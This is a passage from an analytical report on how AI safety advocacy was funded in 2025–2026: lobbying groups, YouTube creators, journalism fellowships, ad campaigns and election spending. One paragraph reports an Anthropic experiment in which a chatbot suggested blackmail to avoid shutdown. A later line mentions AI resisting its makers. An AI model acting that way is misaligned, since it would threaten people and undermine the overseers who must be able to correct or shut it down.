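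He wanted funders to publish their goals, assign points to each and explain any decision that departed from the scores, which would have helped him plan. CAIP never knew how many meetings or amended bills Open Philanthropy expected for the money, and he said he might have turned down the job in 2023 if he had known funders expected more than he could deliver. Another applicant had the same complaint. Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years in public advocacy, spent several weeks negotiating with Open Philanthropy over an AI safety communications project before the funder turned him down without a detailed explanation.

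One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that groups would try to maximize their points, for example by booking hundreds of useless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of meetings and still overrule the total. An LTFF fund manager doubted that any functional fund in the world has "formalized grantmaking criteria", but the published scoring sheets Green-Lowe cited seem to show that some do. The LTFF's own managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and a project needed an average of about 2.9 to be funded, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years. Green-Lowe objected that a single score records a preference without explaining it.

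Another LTFF manager had suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. In principle, funders could use this measure to compare a lobbyist with a laboratory, but the manager had since decided that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to make their best qualitative guess. Green-Lowe thought even a rough estimate would be better than none. He said that if funders couldn't tell projects apart to within a factor of ten, they might as well pick the best category, which he believed was advocacy, and fund every plausible project in it.

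One commenter wrote that very few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, so funds end up with part-timers. The commenter said that a part-timer's judgment takes as long to assess as a full-timer's, but part-timers do perhaps a quarter of the work and leave sooner, and that suspicion of self-dealing also makes it hard to pay competitive salaries. Green-Lowe asked why funds didn't hire experienced grantmakers from ordinary foundations to examine budgets and management while part-time specialists judged the technical questions. This was a good question, particularly for CAIP, since such a person might well have noticed in 2024 that CAIP was hiring too fast.

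Scoring sheets would help most where people broadly agree on what counts as success, and in AI policy they don't. Green-Lowe suggested counting meetings, events, favorable press coverage, endorsements in press releases and edits to bills. CAIP's list of its own accomplishments includes nearly all of these, so it would have scored well under his scheme. Open Philanthropy's doubts were about political skill, which is harder to count. Still, a published scale would have required Open Philanthropy to define political skill, and CAIP could then have argued about the definition before the money ran out.

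### What one closure can prove

One closure isn't enough to show whether funders undervalue advocacy. Young organizations with inexperienced managers often fail, and several other groups were still lobbying on AI risk in September 2025, though most of those Williams described were looking for money. CAIP's closure also doesn't show that frank talk about extinction puts off Congress, since staffers were still willing to meet with CAIP when it ran out of donors.

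CAIP's closure shows that losing one small organization could remove one kind of work from Washington. Williams knew of no other advocacy organization that was still developing comprehensive federal legislation against catastrophic risk and describing it to Congress in those terms. PauseAI US was asking for a global ban, and the others worked on narrower bills, state law, or messages that were easier to accept. CAIP's budget of $1.6 million was about 0.2% of Williams's estimate of the field's annual funding. A funder who valued this kind of work but distrusted CAIP's management could have paid for a replacement, but none had visibly done so by then.

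A second attempt would be better evidence of why CAIP failed. If the same funders supported a similar organization proposed by experienced lobbyists, CAIP's own mistakes would look like the main reason. If they rejected that one too, the funders' bar or the message would be a more likely explanation. Several people told Williams they would be excited to see someone try, and one of his last jobs at CAIP was to compile its internal documents for anyone who did.

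## 2025 and 2026: paying for video, journalism and online creators

CAIP struggled partly because many foundations and charitable accounts can't give to a 501(c)(4). They can fund videos that explain how AI could go wrong, because a charity can spend its whole budget on education.

Funders had already paid for some videos of this kind. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) found about $300,000 in LTFF funding for Robert Miles, who had been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. They also found $2.785 million in Open Philanthropy grants to Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, nearly ten times what the AI Safety Communications Centre received in 2023. In 2025, AI safety groups also began to hire their own video staff and recruit people who already had large audiences.

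### A careers charity makes documentaries

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people find careers working on the world's most pressing problems, and since early 2025 it has concentrated on AI. 80,000 Hours (2025) says it decided to start a video program in mid-2024 because its marketing team had made some successful videos and audiences were moving from text to video. It hired Chana Messinger to run the program and Aric Floyd, a former actor, to present. The program's YouTube channel, AI in Context, launched on 9 July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI might develop.

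In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd said they began with a story because people would watch one without already trusting the channel. They thought a video called "Why AI might pose an existential risk" would need more trust. They wanted to reach thoughtful people who had followed AI loosely and hadn't decided what to make of it. A half-hour film also suits Karnofsky's 2023 advice better than a headline does, because it has time to explain both why AI may become powerful and why that could be dangerous.

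The film had nearly two million views after a week and more than ten million by May 2026. It cost about $126,000, including $75,200 for staff time, or a little over a cent per view. Messinger warned that later films would probably do less well, and they have. The second, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", has passed three million views. The team planned to make its next film about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026) says that all three of the channel's films have passed one million views.

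80,000 Hours had also spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertising and sponsoring YouTubers. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.7 million for its marketing, according to Longterm Wiki. Within months, 80,000 Hours concluded that the advertisements weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough. It planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into its own content, starting with video. It had judged the advertisements by the people they brought in, but in September 2025 it still hadn't decided how to judge the videos, which could also turn out to attract too few promising users for the money.

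Video made 80,000 Hours much more visible with a small team. By early 2026 the team had doubled to four of the organization's 50 staff, compared with 15 in operations, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*. In May the team advertised for another person, whose tasks would include developing a second channel. The salary was $151,000 to $196,000 a year in the San Francisco area.

### Paying people who already have an audience

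According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One collaboration that ControlAI paid for drew 1.6 million views, and a SciShow episode it sponsored drew 1.8 million. SciShow is a popular science channel from the author and YouTuber Hank Green.

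FLI launched a grant program for creators, the Digital Media Accelerator, in 2025. The program had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to FLI's head of communications, Ben Cumming. It planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form, or $1.2 million a year, which is about four times the total grant to the AI Safety Communications Centre. A participant in a forum discussion said that FLI funds Siliconversations, a YouTube channel whose AI safety videos have about two million views.

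Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* asks for creators who already have a following, especially those who would repeatedly cover AI safety in their regular output. Its examples include a TikTok account for daily AI news and an education channel's short series on jobs. In September 2026, FLI gave priority to content about loss of control over AI, harms and incidents, and what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace". FLI had much more experience with mass media than most of the field. Future of Life Institute's *Communications* credits two of its short films about autonomous weapons with more than 75 million views combined, and FLI also buys advertising.

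The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time deal with AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs counted, as did videos about catastrophe. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts mainly about AI and work. She said that about 70% of her audience are women, and that it includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora, who might otherwise never hear from people in AI safety.

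Paying an established creator means giving up some control over the message. Some videos backed by AI safety groups leave out the worst forecasts and cover subjects such as how fast AI is improving. Green said in a statement that he took several views of AI seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". MIRI would not have chosen him as a spokesperson, but his viewers may trust him more because he isn't one. ControlAI also reached far more of them through him than it could have alone.

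Creators also face pressure to make their titles more alarming. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then reached ten million views. The new title was based on a real detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, but it emphasized the most frightening part of the research. Karnofsky's warning about "viral blasts" applies to this kind of success.

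### Minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen wanted to give donors a way to compare channels, much as GiveWell compares charities. Chen works at Manifund, the funding platform that had offered to pass donations on to CAIP, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. They disclosed that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might start a fellowship for creators, so they had some interest in finding that videos were good value.

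Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The first three terms give the total time people spend watching. Where creators didn't supply their own data, the analysis assumed that the average viewer watched a third of a video. *Qa* is the value of the audience, with a random person in the world scoring 1. *Qf* measures how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Miles. *Qm* measures how far the donor agrees with the message, from 1 for the message the donor most wants to spread to −1 for its opposite. Two donors who agree on every fact about a channel can therefore score it differently if one wants a pause in AI development and the other wants more people to take jobs in AI safety.

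Value for money is measured in adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Costs include unpaid work, valued at what the creator could have earned elsewhere, and income from advertising and sponsors is subtracted. For Miles, Abramovitch guessed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, and estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes, which comes to about 32 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience scored 12 and his other factors were 1, so the adjusted result was about 380 minutes per dollar.

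Miles then replied in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the forum version of the analysis. He thought his funding had come to only about $300,000. His own channel had 46 million viewer-minutes, and the estimate had left out his appearances on Computerphile, a channel about computing. Adding those, but leaving out his earliest work, gave 121 million. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. The result depends heavily on which cost is right:

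| | Cost | Viewer-minutes | Minutes per dollar | Multiplied by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $1 million | 31.6 million | 32 | 380 |
| Miles's viewing figures, original cost | $1 million | 121 million | 121 | 1,450 |
| Miles's viewing figures, grants only | $300,000 | 121 million | 404 | 4,850 |

The true figure may be lower than the one in the last row, because neither cost includes what Computerphile spent on its videos. However, one creator's corrections to the guesses about his channel could raise his score almost thirteenfold, and the analysis relied on similar guesses for some other channels.

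The quality scores matter just as much. Michael Trazzi, who makes a podcast and posts interview clips on TikTok, showed that the first estimate of his TikTok viewing was about ten times too low. With the corrected figure and Abramovitch's preferred cost of $26,000, his clips earned about 160 minutes of viewing per dollar. The original quality score of 0.1 would reduce this to 16. Trazzi's own score, which he lowered to 1.0 after another reader objected, would leave it at 160. Abramovitch said the audience score had the most effect, but for these clips the fidelity score had more. Trazzi's audience score was a sixth of Miles's, and his fidelity score was a tenth.

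Miles's score of 12 came from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of whom he met at social events and at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This is useful evidence for a donor who wants to recruit researchers, but of very little use to one who wants to change what voters think. For the second donor, Miles's lead over a channel such as Rational Animations, whose audience scored 4, should probably be smaller.

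Readers also disputed the use of minutes watched as the measure. One would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than have four million watch for an hour, though the second adds up to more viewing time. Abramovitch thought he would choose the hour-long video if five or six million people watched it. When another reader ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, while Miles had 7 and Rational Animations had 5. Spartz replied to such objections that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video. Advertisers want to sell things rather than explain AI, but they have money at stake and a lot of data, so their prices are decent evidence that longer videos have more influence per view.

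Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that a Super Bowl advertisement would deliver about 24, and that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy ten unadjusted minutes per dollar. The gap would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong, but the comparison uses the past performance of channels that were still running. A funder choosing among beginners would also have to pay for those who fail. Mox nevertheless cited about 120 unadjusted minutes per dollar when it proposed a three-month paid fellowship for twenty emerging creators, which it called "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". Abramovitch had said his numbers should not cause large shifts in funding.

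### What viewers do afterwards

Paying for viewing time is worthwhile only if the videos change what people believe or do. The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public mainly through traditional media, surveyed people exposed to its articles and some videos to see how many changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk. Its founder reported in the forum discussion that an average of 22% changed their minds persistently, and estimated that the group's work had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people.

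At a rate of 22%, that total implies more than eight million readers and viewers. The founder admitted that the audience figures, mostly based on newspaper circulation, might be too high. The 22% may also be too high for ordinary readers, since people probably read an article more closely in a survey than in a newspaper. The survey is better evidence that these articles can persuade readers than of how many people they persuaded.

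The maker of an interactive workshop called AI Basics gave a smaller example. The workshop asks participants at the start and end how important they think AI will be. The share who compared it to the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. However, the audiences included people at Cornell, Cambridge and the British Cabinet Office, who are not typical YouTube viewers. The question also measured whether participants thought AI was important, not whether they thought it was dangerous, and Karnofsky worried about people who learned only the first. Like the Observatory, the maker was reporting on his own work.

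The best evidence about how viewers act on these videos comes from the emails they sent to politicians. Trazzi cited a Siliconversations video that led to more than 2,000 emails to representatives from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations, a much larger channel, led to far fewer emails. Trazzi attributed the difference to the Siliconversations video being entirely about sending the email, whereas other creators usually discuss AI risk in general and leave a link below the video. The channel's existing fans may also have been unusually willing to help, so their response rate is not a reliable guide to how millions of strangers would respond.

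This result is awkward for US charities. Emails to legislators are much easier to count than changes of belief, but a video urging viewers to email their legislators about a bill would probably use up some of a charity's small allowance for grassroots lobbying.

### Paying reporters' salaries

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms including Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News, and pays their salaries. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor, and FLI and SFF each gave it between $100,000 and $1 million. Civic Tech Field Guide dates FLI's support to 2024 and SFF's to 2024 and 2025. Tarbell also publishes Shakeel Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* names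 Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

The Examiner accused donors of paying to place reporters in major newsrooms, where the reporters then amplified the donors' concerns. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell". Tarbell says neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI rather than their opinions.

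The Examiner's review is weak evidence of bias because it doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. Anyone who covered AI in 2025 was likely to write about regulation. The Examiner also counted stories about cheating, deepfakes, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centers, which are common subjects for technology reporters and have little to do with extinction. It also found some favorable stories, and it acknowledged that host newsrooms check fellows' work as they check everyone else's.

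But Crosson's reply doesn't fully answer the charge. Donors can influence the news without interfering with any article if they make one kind of reporter free to employ. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. If an editor must cut either a reporter the newsroom pays or one it doesn't, the subsidy will affect what the newsroom covers. Tarbell's editorial rules can protect a fellow from being told what to write, but they can't remove this effect, and the program's purpose is to create more coverage of AI.

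The NBC fellow wrote an article about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including FLI, which helps fund the center that pays the fellow. NBC disclosed the connection, so readers could take it into account, though some would probably have preferred a reporter without the conflict.

Tarbell also funds individual pieces of reporting. Creative Writing News reports that an independent panel of experienced journalists assesses the applications and that donors have no influence on editorial decisions. The panel includes an editor from the Wall Street Journal, a former managing editor at Axios, and Hashim, who edits Tarbell's own publication. The outside judges make it harder for Tarbell to favor its friends, but the panel could more fairly be called independent without Hashim.

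A donor's stated purpose also does not always predict what an outlet will publish. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy gave The Argument, a center-left publication, $1 million for journalism about "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Examiner pointed out that The Argument had since published an article arguing that people need to be able to sue AI companies and a positive review of a book about the danger of human extinction. The grant's description does not show whether the funding influenced this coverage or the writers simply found AI interesting.

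### What audiences are told

FLI requires the creators it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". This is a sensible minimum, but it leaves the details to the creators, who may worry that a prominent notice will put viewers off. The rule is also easier to apply to a single sponsored video than to a channel that receives money to grow or to cover AI regularly. A viewer who sees a notice on one video may not realize that FLI also helped pay for later ones.

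Some critics think the funding serves a hidden commercial interest. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Donald Trump say that AI safety campaigners promote regulation that would favor Anthropic, in which both Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Coefficient Giving declined to comment for The Washington Post's report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

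The investments are real, and a funder that wants creators to disclose its support should be willing to discuss them. But much of what these donors pay for would hurt Anthropic if it succeeded. Moskovitz, for example, gave money to MIRI, which wants to halt the kind of work Anthropic does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticizes the company, denied that campaigners were trying to help AI companies. He was more worried that many people in AI safety were "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

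Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, objected to the funding on both sides. She said it had polarized the field and weakened policy responses when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Disclosing who paid for a video doesn't address this complaint, because viewers may still never see videos about subjects that nobody pays to promote.

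News organizations that investigate these arrangements can also have conflicts of interest. The Washington Post disclosed in its report, which the Inquirer republished, that it has a content partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies whose critics the report describes.

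## 2026: advertising campaigns and election spending

Most of the videos and articles that AI safety funders paid for in 2025 explained the risks and let the audience decide what to do. In 2026, two much larger campaigns asked American voters to push for regulation. FLI bought television advertisements, and Public First Action, a new group, worked to elect sympathetic candidates. Both said they were responding to political committees backed by the AI industry that were already spending heavily to prevent regulation.

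### Protect What's Human

FLI launched its campaign, Protect What's Human, on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026) said in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The $8 million maximum is two and a half times what MIRI planned to spend on all its outreach that year. Several of the five states were considering AI laws, and all were due to elect a senator in November. Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, reported that the state's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertising, which comes to about 11 cents per resident.

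The two main advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children riding bicycles and playing the guitar, farmers in wheat fields and carpenters cutting wood. In one, which Combs describes in *'Protect what's human'*, the narrator asks whether children will still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. In the other, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that the people who built it must build what comes next. That advertisement ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, endorsed the campaign.

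The excerpts from the advertisements that FLI and reporters quoted do not mention extinction, superintelligence or losing control of AI. But FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Cardinal & Pine that AI posed risks to "the human race as a whole" and that people had "a year or two to get a handle on things". He wanted outside experts to test AI systems before release, as regulators require for new drugs.

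An advertisement that ends with "regulate AI" is advocacy as well as education. Under the IRS's numerical test, a charity can spend at most $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying, which is about 3% of $8 million. FLI may have judged that the advertisements did not count as lobbying, or it may have paid for them through its own 501(c)(4), but it did not explain this in its announcement.

The announcement also gives no target for the campaign, so it is hard to know what FLI would count as success. FLI says large majorities in the five states already supported regulating AI. If so, the advertisements could do little to raise support and would have had to make people care more about the issue or contact their legislators. Because FLI started in only five states, it could have checked for these changes by comparing those states with similar ones where nobody saw the advertisements. The announcement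 doesn't mention a plan to do this.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March, a coalition that FLI helped organize published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration has 34 principles under five themes: human liberty, corporate accountability, keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and protecting human experience. The signatories wanted to deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-generated content and make technology executives criminally liable if their products cause serious harm.

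The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI. Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI endorsed it as an individual. The Center for AI and Digital Policy signed as well, though its president, Merve Hickok, objected the next month to the money going into both sides of the AI debate.

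The mixed list of signatories is a good answer to the old fear that campaigning would make AI a partisan issue, since neither party can easily call the declaration the other side's project. But signing requires very little of an organization. A teachers' union, for example, can endorse 34 principles and then lobby only for the few that affect schools.

FLI also polled 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% preferred a future with human control, protection for children, strong privacy rights and liability for companies, while 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. Most Trump voters (73%) and Harris voters (89%) chose the first option. However, that option combined several attractive things, so anyone who cared about even one of them had a reason to choose it. The poll's margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, which is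 what a simple random sample of about 435 people would give, probably because FLI had to weight the answers heavily to match the electorate.

The poll tested some of the declaration's principles separately, and 69% agreed with one that would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. FLI thus put its main worry in a document for activists and in a poll, but kept it out of the television advertisements.

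### Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* describes Public First Action as a 501(c)(4) that advocates AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. The group works with three political committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. These include super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates.

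Carson said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". A legislator who privately favors an AI law may vote against it because she fears the industry will fund her opponent. If she expects Public First to match that spending, she can vote for the law.

On 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. The total is about four times Williams's rough estimate of what the whole field spent on lobbying in a year, and 50 times CAIP's annual budget. Much of the money probably came from people who had never funded AI safety research, but this is hard to confirm because a 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to name its donors.

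Anthropic had given $20 million by June, at most a quarter of the total of at least $80 million. It gave another $20 million in July, which would have brought the total to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to 40% or less. In September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported a total of $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, apparently by combining the June total with the amount Anthropic had given by July.

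### What Anthropic gave

Anthropic and its staff gave political money in several ways, with different restrictions:

| Date in 2026 | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Can it fund election campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February (announced) | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | No, according to Anthropic in July |
| May | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
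| By September | Other Anthropic employees | Public First super PAC | Between $1.26 million and $2.2 million | Yes |
| 21 July (announced) | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | No |
| Shortly before 3 November | Anthropic | California Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts | $900,000 | Yes |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Amodei's gift appears in federal filings. The range for other employees comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of press reports that disagree about the total. Its own search of the filings found four employees who gave about $2.15 million.

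Public statements don't establish whether Anthropic's first donation carried a restriction on election spending from the start. In February, Anthropic (2026) said the money would support public education and promote safeguards, but didn't mention such a restriction. The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would back candidates who supported regulation. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither of its donations could be used to influence any candidate's election.

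The condition restricts Public First Action less than it might seem. Suppose the group has $80 million and plans to spend $30 million on education and $50 million on elections. If a donor then gives it $20 million for education only, it can move $20 million of its other money from education to elections. Gifts for education also help a 501(c)(4) follow the tax rules, since elections can't be its main activity. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) notes that such a group can run "issue" advertisements, which discuss a political topic without telling people how to vote.

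The most general criticism, which applies even if the policies are good, is that AI companies should not buy political influence at all. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies and individuals that gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. It argues that a few very rich donors are drowning out everyone else. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, told The New Republic (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that he would rather none of these committees existed, but since the courts allow them, he preferred that some of the money support regulation.

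Another worry is that Anthropic is paying for rules that suit it. In February, Anthropic called for transparency rules covering only developers of the most powerful models. In July, it said transparency was no longer enough and that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. A company interested only in its own profits would be unlikely to ask for such powers, although it might accept strict rules if it expected rivals to find them harder to follow.

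Anthropic's money could also influence which policies Public First Action leaves out. When Anthropic made the first gift, it listed four priorities: transparency, a federal framework that would not override state laws with weaker ones, chip export controls, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. None of them would stop a company from building superintelligence. The founders may well have chosen these priorities without any pressure, since CAIP had found that congressional staff lost interest when it mentioned a pause. But a group that gets up to 40% of its money from an AI developer would risk losing that money if it changed its position.

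The $900,000 gift to California Democrats is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's bipartisan message. A party spokeswoman said the contributions would "help us elect Democrats up and down the ballot", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026).

### What the election money bought

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. That is just about compatible with Anthropic's condition. The group had raised at least $100 million by July, including $40 million from Anthropic, which leaves at least $60 million from other donors, and it presumably raised more later.

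Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each led work on a major state AI law. Leading the Future had 41 winners among its 48 candidates, but many of them were running in safe seats. These success rates mostly reflect how willing each side was to back candidates who might lose.

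Public First spent $15 million, nearly a quarter of its money, supporting Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic primary for the House in June. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their safety procedures, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters had hardly rejected the issue. But Bores was the kind of politician Public First had promised to protect, and other legislators could see that he lost despite having almost twice as much outside money behind him as against him.

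The defeat may still have helped the campaign for AI regulation. Public First's organizers attributed their surge in donations that month to anger at the industry's attacks on candidates who favored regulation. Brockman later withdrew a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected.

The best evidence that Public First's money changed a result comes from North Carolina, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her March primary with more than $1.6 million in support from the group. The race was close enough that the money could have decided it, as could many other factors.

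The November results are much weaker evidence of either network's influence, because both mostly stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). Shortly before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly overall.

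Voters had become more hostile to AI. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win control of Congress. Opponents of data centers mainly cite the environment and the quality of life nearby, but FLI's advertisements and Public First's stated priorities were about other issues. Some of the newer election spending also came from groups more hostile to the industry. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against each of two House candidates, one from each party, and both lost.

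The Democrats' victory makes regulation more likely, but it also revives the fear that AI regulation will become a partisan issue. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that it would need 60 votes in the Senate. If Republicans come to see regulation as a Democratic cause, a campaign could fail to get a law passed even after winning many elections.

### Children and jobs before extinction

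The 2026 campaigns focused much more on children and work than on extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit staffed mostly by former marketers, made the main published case for this emphasis.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. Among parents, 67% said they would worry if their child had a romance with an AI, and 52% if their child had a friendship with one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Seismic found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships.

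That ranking should be interpreted carefully. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025), whose first two authors work at Seismic, reports that about 60% of people in several polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI, which is as high as the figure for relationships. People therefore seem to take the danger seriously when asked about it, but to consider it unlikely or to care more about other things.

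Survey results can also depend heavily on wording. Seismic's respondents expected AI to do more good in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" than in any other area. The forum post *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* describes this as surprising, because experts worry that AI will help people engineer viruses. A commenter suggested that respondents were probably thinking about the next Covid. Respondents may also have understood "existential risk" differently from the people who wrote the survey.

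Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. For campaigners, this test is better evidence than a ranking of people's worries because it compares the messages themselves. But people often say they will act on a message and then don't.

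The paper gives three psychological reasons for the result. People become defensive when reminded of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. It also notes that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through FLI's pause letter and the CAIS statement, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. One apparent counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did move the public. The paper argues that viewers then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

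Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, has had a different experience. He told an audience of video creators that he tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", and that they want to hear more. This is weak evidence, since these strangers have time to talk and are hearing it from a friendly AI researcher. But it suggests that a message that fails as a short advertisement can work in conversation.

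The campaigns' public statements differ mainly in whether they mention losing control of AI:

| | Extinction or loss of control | Children | Work | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's advertisements | Not in the quoted text | A main subject | A main subject | "Regulate AI" |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Shutdown controls and a conditional ban on superintelligence | Protection from manipulative AI | AI should serve people, not replace them | Criminal liability for executives |
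| Public First's founders in June | Not mentioned | "Protecting children" | "Defending American workers" | Safeguards in general |
| Anthropic's first announcement | Systems acting outside their users' control | Mentioned briefly | Job growth | Transparency |

This can reasonably be seen as good communication. FLI is open about its opinion of superintelligence, having organized a widely reported petition to prohibit it only a few months earlier. A parent in Iowa who worries about chatbots has a real problem that regulation could help with, and a minute of television is a poor place to explain why an AI system might resist its makers. Opponents also use the extreme message against the field. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an OpenAI executive blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's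 name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

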